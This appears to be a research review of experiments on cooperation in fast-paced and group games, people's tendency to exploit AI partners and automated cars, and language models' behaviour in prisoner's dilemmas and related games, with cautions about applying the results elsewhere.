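In Dal Bó's turn-based experiment, people cooperated more when a random draw ended the game than when they knew the number of rounds. *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, 2015) found the opposite for short, fast-paced games. The players, mostly students in Bologna, could switch actions six or seven times a second and played 23 games, each against a different person. The games lasted either exactly 20 or 60 seconds, or a random time that averaged 20 or 60 seconds. The payoffs per second were *R* = 1, *S* = −2, *T* = 2 and *P* = 0. The table gives the share of time that individual players spent cooperating.

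| Average length | Fixed ending: mean (median) | Random ending: mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 65.5% (84.0%) | 66.9% (84.8%) |
| 20 seconds | 63.3% (79.2%) | 52.3% (47.0%) |

Bigoni and colleagues attribute the low cooperation in short random games to people learning more slowly that cooperation earns more, rather than to incentives. They calculate that players who react after one second could sustain cooperation even in games lasting only two seconds on average. But some random games end before a cooperator can respond to a defector, so the defector comes out ahead. Bigoni and colleagues estimate that defecting against someone who cooperates conditionally earned an average of 0.48 per second in short random games and 0.14 in short fixed ones. Mutual cooperation earned 1 per second in both, but its advantage was harder to see when the endings were random.

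Unlike fixed games, random games vary in length, and players can't predict when they will end. To separate these two effects, Bigoni and colleagues ran further sessions with the same lengths as the short random games but announced each length beforehand. Average cooperation in these sessions was 57.1%, about halfway between the fixed and random figures. They conclude that unpredictability mattered more than variation in length. Their regression supports this once it adjusts for players' personal characteristics, but the raw averages don't show which mattered more.

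Experience also led pairs to defect later, whereas people in turn-based games with a known ending generally learn to defect earlier. In the 60-second fixed games, pairs' final break from cooperation came 17.7 seconds before the end in the first six games and 7.1 seconds before the end in the last five. In the 20-second games, it moved from 7.4 to 3.8 seconds before the end. Under these payoffs, a player gains by defecting when the time left is less than twice the reaction delay. Cooperators who met a defector at the start of a short fixed game took about 1.4 seconds to give up, which would put the cut-off at 2.8 seconds. Players in the short games were therefore getting closer to this cut-off with practice.

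Each condition had only two sessions of 24 people, and the type of ending made no clear difference in the longer games. The safest conclusion is that an advantage for random endings in turn-based games may not hold at a fast pace. It would be premature to assume that the reverse is true everywhere.

### Larger groups

Friedman and Oprea's result came from pairs. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in multiplayer dilemmas*, ran continuous games with groups of two, three, four, six and nine. The games ended at random, after 60 seconds on average. The payoffs for full cooperation, full defection, a lone cooperator and a lone defector were the same for every group size, so larger groups did not face a greater temptation to defect. Average cooperation still fell steadily with group size, from 57% in pairs to 13% in groups of nine. Pairs and groups of three learned to cooperate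 more over the session, but larger groups did not, and they rarely got everyone to cooperate at once.

The results for pairs agree well with the earlier work. One of the three payoff matrices was equivalent to the one used in Bologna, and pairs playing it cooperated 65.5% of the time, compared with 66.9% in Bigoni and colleagues' long random games.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the effect of group size to uncertainty about what the others will do. Suppose each of the others independently starts out cooperating with probability *p*, and everyone defects for good once anyone has defected. In a group of *N*, cooperation then lasts only if all *N* − 1 others start out cooperating, which has probability *p*ᴺ⁻¹. With their mildest payoffs, a one-second reaction delay and an average game of one minute, their formula gives cooperation the higher expected payoff if *p* is above about 2%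 with a single partner, but above about 60% with eight. Players in a group also couldn't target their retaliation, because they could see how many others were cooperating but not who had defected, and any player who retaliated reduced everybody's payoff.

*Continuous Time and Communication in a Public-goods Experiment* (Oprea, Charness and Friedman, 2014) shows how much conversation can help people cooperate. Players in groups of four each received 25 tokens and used a slider to set their contribution to a common fund. Each token contributed returned 0.3 tokens to every player. Some groups could move the slider at any time during ten minutes, while others made one decision a minute.

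The reaction-delay formula suggests that continuous play should have sustained cooperation well. Each player gets 30 if everyone contributes everything and 25 if nobody contributes, while a player who alone contributes nothing gets 47.5. If the other three withdrew their contributions a second after a defection, defecting would pay only in the last 4.5 seconds of the ten minutes. But the median contribution in continuous play was about 16% of the maximum. This was roughly three tokens more than with one decision a minute, a statistically weak difference. Contributions declined over time at both paces.

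Oprea and colleagues blame coordination problems. In a pair, a brief switch to cooperation is clearly an invitation to the other player. In a group of four, each person may think it's someone else's turn to respond. When the players could type messages freely, the median contribution in continuous play rose almost immediately to 100% and stayed there. With the same chat but only one decision a minute, the median contribution was less than half as high. Agreements among all four players almost never broke down in continuous play, where the others could object and respond at once. Buttons for short messages such as "go left" and "stay still" had no significant effect. Each condition had only five or six groups, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

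### Actions with many levels

Martínez-Martínez and Normann repeated their experiment with different people and replaced the two buttons with a slider, so that players could choose any level between full defection and full cooperation. Cooperation fell sharply. The slider could have helped by letting cautious players start with a small contribution and raise it if others did the same, but hardly anyone did this.

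The regression gives a coefficient of −0.289 for the slider, or a drop of 29 percentage points in cooperation. This isn't the average drop, because the regression allows the effect to vary with group size, payoffs, experience and game length. For a one-minute game with the mildest payoffs, halfway through the session, the estimated drop is about 25 points for pairs and essentially zero for groups of nine, which already cooperated very little.

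It is unclear why the slider reduced cooperation so much, but a likely reason is that a partial move is hard to interpret. Someone who drops from 100% to 80% might be testing the others, making a mistake or starting to defect, and the others must decide how strongly to respond. Incentives don't explain the effect, because with the mildest payoffs partial cooperation is theoretically as easy to sustain as full cooperation. Earlier evidence is mixed. Martínez-Martínez and Normann cite an experiment by Gangadharan and Nikiforakis in which having ten actions instead of two made no difference to pairs, and somewhat reduced cooperation in groups of four only in the early rounds. The four players in the public goods experiment also used a slider, so group size may not be the only reason continuous play helped them so little.

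### What to measure in the target setting

The pairs in Friedman and Oprea's experiment had close to ideal conditions for cooperation. People who apply the result to other settings without checking for those conditions will usually overestimate cooperation, while those who rely on turn-based results can underestimate it.

- Reaction delay. Measure the time from the start of a defection until the partner's response begins to cost the defector. This includes noticing, deciding and moving. Multiply it by (*T* − *P*)/(*R* − *P*) and compare the result with the length of the encounter. Ignoring fast replies makes a prediction from turn-based games too low. Ignoring slow ones, such as those of a language-model agent that needs several seconds to act, makes a prediction from continuous games too high.
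- Visibility. Check what share of defections the partner notices, and how soon. Players in the continuous games could see immediately that someone had defected, and Bigoni and colleagues warn that imperfect observation could limit cooperation or remove it altogether. Leaving this out makes the prediction too high.
- The ending. Record how long encounters last and whether people know when they will end. If encounters are short and end unpredictably, cooperation rates from fixed-length games are likely to be too high. If people know the deadline but can respond quickly, rates from turn-based games are likely to be too low. Also check whether a defection can settle the matter by itself. Oprea and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment by Dorsey in which people could revise their contributions in real time but earned money only from their final choices, and continuous time did little for contributions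 in the standard public goods game. A car that has taken the gap at a merge has likewise already got what it wanted, so rates from games with payoffs that build up by the second would be too high.
- Group size. Count everyone whose cooperation is needed, and find out whether they can talk freely. Applying results from pairs to a larger group gives a prediction that is too high. Applying results from silent groups to people who can talk gives one that is too low.
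- Levels of action. Find out whether people can cooperate partially and whether others can recognise a partial defection. Results from two-button games will probably be too high for settings with many levels, and the error will be largest for pairs and small groups.

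## How people treat a machine partner

Most findings about cooperation come from people playing with other people. Before applying one to a setting with AI systems, a researcher has to check whether people behave the same way when a partner is, or may be, a machine. If they cooperate less, they may be protecting themselves from a machine they expect to be selfish, or taking advantage of one they expect to cooperate. Proof that the machine is reliable should increase cooperation in the first case but could reduce it further in the second.

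### Equal trust, unequal treatment

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine online experiments run to find out which reason applies. People played a game once for money with either an anonymous person or an AI agent, and predicted what their partner would do. In the first four experiments, the instructions described the AI as developed to reason like a human, and its choices imitated those of human players.

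Karpus and colleagues used a trust game as well as the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt. The first player can end the game at once with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player then either gives both players 70 points or takes 100 and leaves the first player with nothing. A second player who gets to choose therefore knows that the first player has cooperated.

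| Game | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

People expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a human, and none of the differences was statistically significant. They cooperated less with the AI than with a human only in roles where they could gain by exploiting it. The first player in the trust game cannot gain this way, and in this stag hunt a player who defects against a cooperator gets 50 points instead of 100. The stag hunt result also counts against the idea that people mainly want to beat machines, since defecting against a cooperative AI would have given them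 50 points and the AI none.

The evidence for a gap is much stronger in the trust game than in the other two games that showed one. The gaps in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken were each 13 points, with about 100 people per group. Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, and both results would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided test.

In another game, the second player's kindness was unmistakable, because helping the first player meant taking a risk with no prospect of extra money. The first player then chose between an equal split and keeping everything. Of the first players who reached this choice, 43% shared with a human and 22% with an AI. Those who kept everything felt less guilty if their partner was an AI.

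The gap between how people treat humans and machines may not exist in every country. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the 604 Americans from the original experiments. The Japanese participants cooperated with AI agents as much as with humans, and felt much the same about exploiting either. Karpus and colleagues had predicted some exploitation in Japan too, though possibly less than in the United States. The study can't show which differences between the countries explain the result, and one online sample from each is weak evidence about a whole country. The result is still a good reason not to apply an American figure to a Japanese workplace.

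### Machines that play on somebody's behalf

People may exploit an AI because doing so harms nobody. Karpus and colleagues told some participants that the AI earned money for the institution it represented, and they still exploited it in the trust game. But people may mind harming an institution less than harming a person, so a better test is to give the machine's earnings to another participant.

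In Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, ChatGPT made decisions on behalf of participants, who received the resulting payoffs. The main experiment had 2,905 people and five games. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was 56% when the partner decided personally and 49% when ChatGPT decided for the partner. Cooperation in the stag hunt fell from 76% to 70%, and the share of people who trusted their partner in the trust game fell from 74% to 62%. Letting participants tailor ChatGPT to their own personality did not restore the payoffs.

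So a human beneficiary doesn't remove the gap, but Dvorak and colleagues found a different mix of reasons for it. Their participants rated the AI as less trustworthy and less cooperative than people, which would explain why cooperation fell even in the stag hunt, where a player gains nothing by exploiting a cooperative partner. Participants also cared less about equality when the AI decided. They usually had to give separate answers for human and AI decisions, and seeing the two side by side may have exaggerated the difference.

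Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting the machine*, also used an artificial agent that acted for a human. They found no difference between cooperation with the agent and with other humans in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, but people cooperated less with the agent when the game was repeated a fixed number of times. By comparing choices with beliefs, they found that people were more likely to defect against the agent while expecting it to cooperate.

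The true gap may be small, which could explain why the one-shot result seems to contradict the other two studies. If cooperation is about 50% and the gap is 7 percentage points, as in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, a study comparing separate groups needs about 800 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it, and laboratory experiments rarely recruit that many.

The gap may be larger in repeated games because people can watch the agent cooperate before they decide whether to exploit it. In Karpus and colleagues' experiments, when players knew that their partner had cooperated, the gap was 41 points for second players in the trust game and 21 points at the end of the kindness game. It was 13 points in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, where players had to guess. This explanation is untested, but if it is right, people will exploit a machine more in settings where they can see it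 cooperate from moment to moment than in a one-shot game with hidden choices.

### One machine among several people

Groups seem to behave differently from pairs. In *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) had 236 people play ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. Each player received 100 tokens a round, and the experimenters multiplied the common fund by 1.5 before splitting it equally. The fourth player was always a simple program that gave everything, gave nothing, or matched the group's average from the round before. The experimenters told some groups that this player was an AI and others that it was a human.

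Contributions began at roughly 40 to 50 tokens and fell to about 30 to 40 under both labels. The estimated difference between labels was half a token, with a 90% confidence interval from 3.9 tokens less in the AI-labelled groups to 2.9 tokens more. People gave more when the others had given more in the previous round. Mutzner and colleagues conclude that people respond to the group's behaviour rather than the partner's identity.

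That conclusion is about the behaviour of the group. The program's own strategy made no significant difference either, although it ranged from giving everything to giving nothing. Players saw only the total contribution, so they couldn't tell what the fourth player had done and had no way to reward or punish it. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that a machine will earn cooperation by behaving well.

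The usual gap could also be present but smaller, because only one of a player's three partners in a group of four is a machine. In Karpus and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, cooperation was about 27% lower with an AI than with a human. A third of that reduction would be 9% of an average contribution of about 40 tokens, or 3.6 tokens, which is just inside Mutzner and colleagues' interval. That interval is probably too narrow, because their model allows for differences between individuals but not for the influence that three people in the same group have on one another.

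Mutzner and colleagues suggest that the human majority in their groups prevented a drop in cooperation. They contrast their result with an experiment by Makovi and colleagues, in which people cooperated less when they believed that all their partners were machines, an effect known as the "machine penalty". For a target setting, it is therefore more useful to record the share of machines than only whether any are present. A crew of five people and one robot resembles Mutzner and colleagues' groups, while a person who works alone among six robots is closer to Makovi and colleagues' experiment.

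### Machines that retaliate

Karpus and colleagues found that people cooperate with an AI when doing so benefits them, so retaliation by the AI should narrow the gap between how much people cooperate with AI and with other people. Consistent with this, *Facing the Grim Truth* found high cooperation in long games against computer opponents that retaliated permanently after one defection. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) had people play an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma against learning algorithms that either imitated humans or maximised profit. The theoretical threshold for cooperation predicted people's behaviour better when they faced the profit-maximising algorithms. People seem to calculate more when they think their opponent is doing the same.

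Conversation may help too. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 126 people could chat with an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 during indefinitely repeated games, and they cooperated with it at high rates. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) tested agents with cooperative, selfish and fair personas on 1,152 people in a prisoner's dilemma with messages beforehand. The fair agents, which balanced their own interest against the common interest but slightly favoured their own, overcame the penalty. This suggests that making a machine as generous as possible isn't necessarily the best way to get people to cooperate with it.

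Retaliation doesn't fully solve the problem, though. In the experiment by Makovi and colleagues, punishment alone raised cooperation with machines but left a gap, which closed only when players could also reward each other. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found their gap in repeated games, where a partner can respond in later rounds. *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026) also describes an earlier repeated game in which people cooperated more with bots than with humans, until they learned that they were facing bots. The bots were equally skilled in both conditions, so knowing their identity was enough to remove the advantage.

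### When people only suspect AI

In many settings people don't know whether a machine is involved. A colleague's message may come from an assistant program, or another driver may be following automated advice. Dvorak and colleagues tested this by letting participants in one condition secretly hand their decision to ChatGPT. Participants delegated about 41% of the time. Their partners expected this, but behaved no worse than people who knew they were dealing with a human.

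Atella-Suri and Kube found the opposite in an experiment in April 2026. Their main comparison involved 161 people who were not allowed to use AI. Half learned that nobody in their group of four could use it, and the other half learned that some members might. Everyone then played two games once:

- In a public goods game with 20 tokens each, people who thought others might use AI gave 7.4 tokens on average, compared with 9.5 in the other condition. This is a reduction of about 22%.
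- In a "weakest-link" game, each player has 20 hours, and the return on a joint project depends on the member who puts in the fewest. Average effort was 10.4 hours when others might use AI and 12.6 when they could not, a reduction of about 18%.

The second result surprised Atella-Suri and Kube, who had expected AI advice to help groups settle on high effort. The drop probably came from doubt about the other members, as people expected 9.4 hours from them rather than 11.4. Exploitation doesn't explain it, because nobody in the weakest-link game can profit by giving less than everyone else. In the public goods game, expected contributions hardly differed (7.3 and 7.8 tokens), but people who suspected AI use thought that others would regard a smaller contribution as appropriate. They also felt less close to the other members.

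Atella-Suri and Kube asked two chatbots for advice on the public goods game 100 times each. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant advised giving nothing in 95 runs, while Gemini 3 Fast advised giving nothing in 43 and everything in 54. In the weakest-link game, ChatGPT mostly advised no effort and Gemini nearly always advised the maximum. Someone who knows only that a partner "may use AI" has little idea which advice the partner is getting, so doubt about that partner is reasonable.

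The two studies may disagree because only Atella-Suri and Kube included a condition without AI. Every condition in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment involved ChatGPT, so even the people facing a human knew that AI was part of the game. If its presence lowered cooperation in every condition, comparing those conditions would have missed the drop. Atella-Suri and Kube's design is therefore better suited to predicting what happens when AI first enters a workplace. But their evidence is modest, because the test for contributions was one-sided with a p-value of 0.042, and each condition had only about 80 people.

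### What drivers do near automated cars

Traffic is an obvious place to look for exploitation outside the laboratory. Adam Millard-Ball used game theory to predict it, because if an automated car always yields, other road users do best by always going first.

Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, compared how closely human drivers cut in front of automated and human-driven vehicles. In sensor recordings from Waymo's automated cars on American roads, they identified 706 lane changes by human drivers in front of the Waymo car and 3,172 in front of another human-driven vehicle nearby. The median gap at the moment of entry was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo car and 9.57 metres in front of a human driver. At similar speeds, the gaps were 7.51 and 9.25 metres, so speed alone does not account for the difference.

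Drivers left less than 10 metres in 68% of cut-ins in front of the Waymo car and 52% of those in front of human-driven cars, but gaps under 5 metres were rarer with the Waymo car, at 9% against 14%. If drivers showed the Waymo car no consideration at all, one would expect very short gaps to be more common with it too.

Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Drivers may deliberately exploit a car that will give way, or they may have learned that it brakes reliably and judged, perhaps correctly, that a shorter gap is safe. Drivers who cut in front of the Waymo car were going faster than it by a median of 6.9 km/h, compared with 3.8 km/h for human-driven targets, and Alhuraish and colleagues count this difference as evidence of exploitation. That inference is doubtful, because a faster car that pulls in ahead is moving away from the car behind. This makes a short gap less dangerous,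 so the speed difference could itself be a reason drivers accepted one.

The difference could also have arisen because the Waymo car measured distances to itself directly but had to estimate the distance between two other vehicles from the side or from behind. The recordings also contain one Waymo car and many human drivers, so we can't tell from the raw counts whether people cut in front of the Waymo car more often.

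In most earlier studies, drivers left automated cars less room. Alhuraish and colleagues cite a field experiment by Soni and colleagues in which people accepted smaller gaps near an automated car and followed it more closely. Soni and colleagues thought people were exploiting the car's defensive driving. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) reviews several studies in which drivers followed automated cars more closely, and one in which only aggressive and moderate drivers became more aggressive near them. But a driver who follows a car closely gains nothing at its expense, so the shorter distance may be a sign of comfort rather than exploitation. The review also cites researchers who warn that data collected by the automated cars themselves may be biased.

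Simulated driving allows more control. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports an online driving experiment in which people took the right of way from an automated car. A car that adapted its driving to punish them significantly reduced repeat offences, which fits the laboratory evidence on retaliation. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) reports that, among people who noticed a difference in how the cars drove, about half responded assertively, for instance by overtaking, and about half kept further away. Some of them described the automated cars as aggressive. These opposite responses could cancel out in an average across drivers.

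Together, the road studies support the prediction that human drivers will claim more space from automated cars, but they don't confirm the laboratory explanation for it. Karpus and colleagues found that people treated humans and machines differently even when they expected the same behaviour from both. On the road, drivers have good reason to expect different behaviour. In their version of chicken, a player who gives way earns 70 points if the other player also gives way and 20 if not, while a player who presses on earns 100 if the other gives way and nothing if not. Pressing on earns more on average whenever the other player's chance of giving way is above 40%. A selfish driver who is certain that another car will yield should therefore press on, whether a person or a program is driving that car.

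To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to run the same driving software in marked and unmarked cars, so that only the label differs. It is also useful to keep the label the same and vary the driving. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026) does this in a simulator, where people meet automated cars with three driving styles at junctions, including one that never yields and one that imitates human drivers. If people stop pushing in once a car no longer gives way, changing its driving policy will matter more than hiding that it is automated. Either experiment would be a better guide to the motorway merge than a cooperation rate from a one-shot game. Neither would settle how pedestrians will behave, since they risk far more than drivers if they misjudge whether a car will stop.

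## What language models' choices in games show about other situations

Predicting what will happen when people and machines act together also requires knowing how the machines will behave. If the machine is a language-model agent, researchers can have the model play simple games and record its choices. Some researchers use these records to predict how the model itself will act elsewhere. Others use them to estimate what people would do, because human subjects are slower and more expensive. A model may be predictable even if it behaves nothing like a person, but using it in place of people is much more demanding because it must respond to changes in the game as they do.

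### Showing the payoffs changes the choice

In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested models on stories instead of payoff tables. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to turn risks listed in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public catalogue, into stories that each matched one of six two-player games. In one story, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same decision. The story describes the four possible outcomes in words, and the two sides' ranking of them makes it a prisoner's dilemma.

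Fifteen models each played both sides of 1,535 stories. They made the choices with the highest total payoff 61% of the time overall and 47% of the time in the prisoner's dilemmas. The models differed widely. In the prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus made those choices 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%.

Cobben and colleagues then added numerical payoffs to the same stories. Across the 14 models tested with and without these payoffs, equilibrium play in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken rose by an average of 7.7 percentage points, and socially best choices fell by 10.6 points. The two changes can differ in size because an outcome where only one player cooperates is neither an equilibrium nor socially best in the prisoner's dilemma, but can be both in chicken.

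The stories already made clear which outcomes were better, so the numbers added no new incentive. Cobben and colleagues suggest that the numbers prompt more self-interested reasoning. However, the average describes few of the models well. Socially best choices fell by 15 to 30 points in the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash and two small models, hardly changed in Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and two others, and rose in Grok 4.1 Fast.

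When the models saw only the payoffs of 490 prisoner's dilemmas, with no story, they chose the equilibrium 91% of the time on average. This result is harder to interpret because removing the story also removes everyone except the two players. In the story, a model might cooperate by limiting autonomous weapons for the sake of civilians, who don't appear in the payoff table. The 10.6-point drop doesn't have this problem because the civilians were still in the story.

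A cooperation rate measured with a visible payoff table is therefore likely to underestimate cooperation in a setting where nobody states the payoffs, such as the motorway merge. The error could be large for some models and negligible for others. But if the agent will see its profit or score while it works, the rate measured with the table is the better estimate. The ranking of models can also change, because a model whose cooperation rate falls by 20 percentage points when payoffs are shown can drop below one whose rate stays the same.

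### Cooperation with and without supporting rules

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models almost never cooperated in one-shot games. Six models played the prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a three-player public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price and the one with the lower price gets a bonus. Only the oldest model, GPT-4o, cooperated often.

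However, Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points. Defection was the correct way to follow that instruction in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, so these results are weak evidence about how models behave without that instruction.

The experiment is more informative about rules that support cooperation, because the instruction stayed the same when the rules changed. Under repetition, players had an 80% chance of meeting the same partner again after each round. Under reputation, they got a new partner each round and could see that partner's record. Under mediation, they could let a third party choose for them according to a plan everyone knew. Under contracts, they could agree on payments that depended on what each player did. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them.

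The table shows how much of the gain from full cooperation the models achieved. The last column gives the result of a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

| Rules | Equal mix of models | After simulated selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with the records of partners' past partners | 23% | not tested |
| Reputation, with partners' own records only | 32% | not tested |
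| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Full cooperation can be an equilibrium under all of these rules, so theory alone wouldn't have predicted such different results. The low cooperation rates under reputation matter most for settings like a road, where partners keep changing. Under reputation, the models even cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

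In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the models' choices differed little whether the chance of another round was 70%, 80% or 90%. People usually cooperate more as this chance rises. But with the payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues used, the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation once the chance reaches 50%. All three values were above that threshold, so the models may still respond to changes that cross it.

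Rules meant to support cooperation can also backfire. When Cobben and colleagues added descriptions of such rules to their stories, a mediator raised the share of socially best choices by 31 percentage points. In chicken, however, messages between the players raised the rate of mutual crashes from 6% to 26%, and contracts raised it to 38%. Models that learned the other side would swerve often went straight. Similarly, if an automated car announces that it will give way at a merge, another car's software could respond by driving ahead.

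### The same game in different units and languages

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves a game unchanged, just as quoting prices in pence instead of pounds leaves them unchanged. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models play the same way when payoffs are scaled. Five models each played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves, with payoffs presented as penalties to minimise. The researchers used ten scaling factors between 0.01 and 1,000 and wrote the prompts in five languages. They also told each player either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish".

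In the table, the persona effect is the cooperation rate of "cooperative" players minus that of "selfish" ones, in percentage points. Games with small penalties are those where no penalty was above 1.

| Model | Lowest and highest cooperation across scales | Persona effect, small penalties | Persona effect, larger penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% to 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% to 68% | −14 | +2 |
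| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% to 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% to 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% to 91% | −44 | −30 |

Cooperation changed with the scale in every model, but often in different directions, so the average across models varied by only 15 points. Within each model, the effect was about twice as large in some languages as in others. Language may not be the only reason for this difference, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but told players to maximise a reward.

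The strangest result is that "selfish" players often cooperated more than "cooperative" ones. Han and colleagues don't identify the cause, but a misreading of the payoffs could explain it. At the original scale, each player's penalty is 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets no penalty and the cooperator gets 10. If a model mistook these penalties for points, cooperating would earn it more whatever its partner did (10 instead of 6 against a defector, and 2 instead of 0 against a cooperator), while mutual defection would give the pair its highest total. The game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but with the roles of the two actions swapped, so a selfish model would cooperate and a cooperative one would defect.

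This explanation is untested, but *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports a similar case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to maximise penalties instead of minimising them when the prompt was in Vietnamese and the penalties were small. Asking a model before the game starts which of two outcomes is better for it would catch such mistakes.

The order in which options are listed can affect a model's choices. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Reversing the order of the two actions in a repeated prisoner's dilemma cut cooperation by 58 points in Qwen3-14B and 40 points in Llama 3.1. Such large effects were unusual. Changes to how the same information was presented had a statistically significant effect in 8 of 71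 comparisons, whereas changes to the content, such as a new persona, did so in 56 of 111.

### Language models in place of people

A model that stands in for people should reproduce more than their average behaviour. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared nine open-weight models with people who had played a prisoner's dilemma on one of two large networks. Each player chose one action per round for all their neighbours. One network was a regular grid where everyone had four neighbours, and on the other people had between 2 and 16. Each network also had a condition in which the links changed at random every round.

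Llama 4 came closest to the human average on the grid, so Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used it for the detailed comparison. The table shows average cooperation, with the standard deviation across individuals in brackets.

| Network | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Grid, changing neighbours | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
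| Uneven network, changing neighbours | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

Llama 4's cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as people's did, and its averages were within 10 points of theirs. In three of the four conditions, its agents differed from one another much less than people did. On the uneven network, changing neighbours lowered cooperation by 8 points among people but raised it by 5 in the simulation. The simulated averages seem to come from one run per condition, so that reversal may not be reliable.

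Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also examined how players responded to their neighbours. On the grid with fixed neighbours, when the same share of neighbours cooperated, a Llama 4 agent that had just cooperated was typically about 40 percentage points more or less likely than a person to cooperate again. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random reduced this difference to about 26 points.

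Suppose a warehouse manager wants to know whether robots that always give way will make staff more considerate, and staff now give way 40% of the time. If staff tend to copy those around them, the robots should help, but if each person gives way 40% of the time whatever others do, the robots will change nothing. The manager can't learn which is true from a language model that matches only the average.

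Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, looked directly at the effect of changing partners. In the human data they used, from an experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues, people cooperated in 56.1% of choices when they kept the same partner for 100 rounds and 28.5% when partners changed. Most of the five small open models showed no comparable drop:

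- Qwen cooperated in every round of both conditions.
- Gemma fell only from 93% to 88%, and Falcon stayed above 87%.
- Llama cooperated more when partners changed, and Phi rose from 28% to 50%.

The study, written at an American high school, is small, and each model played only one 100-round game per condition. The condition with changing partners paired the model with an agent that had no memory, so the partner's behaviour may also have differed between conditions. The prompt listed the cooperative option first, so a model that favours the first option would look cooperative in both conditions.

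Bin Tareaf's results support the same conclusion for public goods games. In the first round, eight of eleven models contributed amounts close to those in human experiments, but by the tenth round none did. People usually contribute less over time, while seven of the models gave more at the end than at the start. A simple program that based its contributions on what others gave reproduced the human decline better than nearly all the language models. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, no model's average cooperation rate fell within the 20% to 50% range that Bin Tareaf took from human studies.

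Small open models may be worse substitutes for human participants than larger ones. The commercial models in CoopEval did cooperate less when partners changed. However, they had been told to maximise their own points, and Tewolde and colleagues didn't compare them with people in the same games. For now, language models are useful for trying out instructions or suggesting hypotheses before an experiment. Using one to estimate how people will respond to a new rule or partner requires human data on that response, which researchers often hope to avoid collecting.

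### Whether models recognise textbook games

The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks and articles, so a language model may have learned the solution along with the game. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) builds a theory on this possibility. It treats a person's choice as the game-theoretic solution plus a correction, *δ*, which arises because people have limited ability to calculate. For a language model, *δ* should be close to zero in famous games, because the model can retrieve the solution from its training data.

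Some results from the prisoner's dilemma conflict with the theory that models retrieve textbook solutions. Teo cites a study in which GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time in a one-shot game, compared with 37% for people. Since the textbook solution is to defect, retrieving it should make a model less cooperative than people. The 91% equilibrium rate that Cobben and colleagues found with bare payoffs fits the theory better, but it doesn't prove retrieval, because a capable model can find the dominant choice by comparing the four payoffs.

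*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models reason about repeated prisoner's dilemmas even though their training data includes the literature on them. Its evidence includes distinctive styles of play and written explanations that respond to the opponent's behaviour. The explanations are weak evidence, because training data that describes a strategy can also include the usual justification for it.

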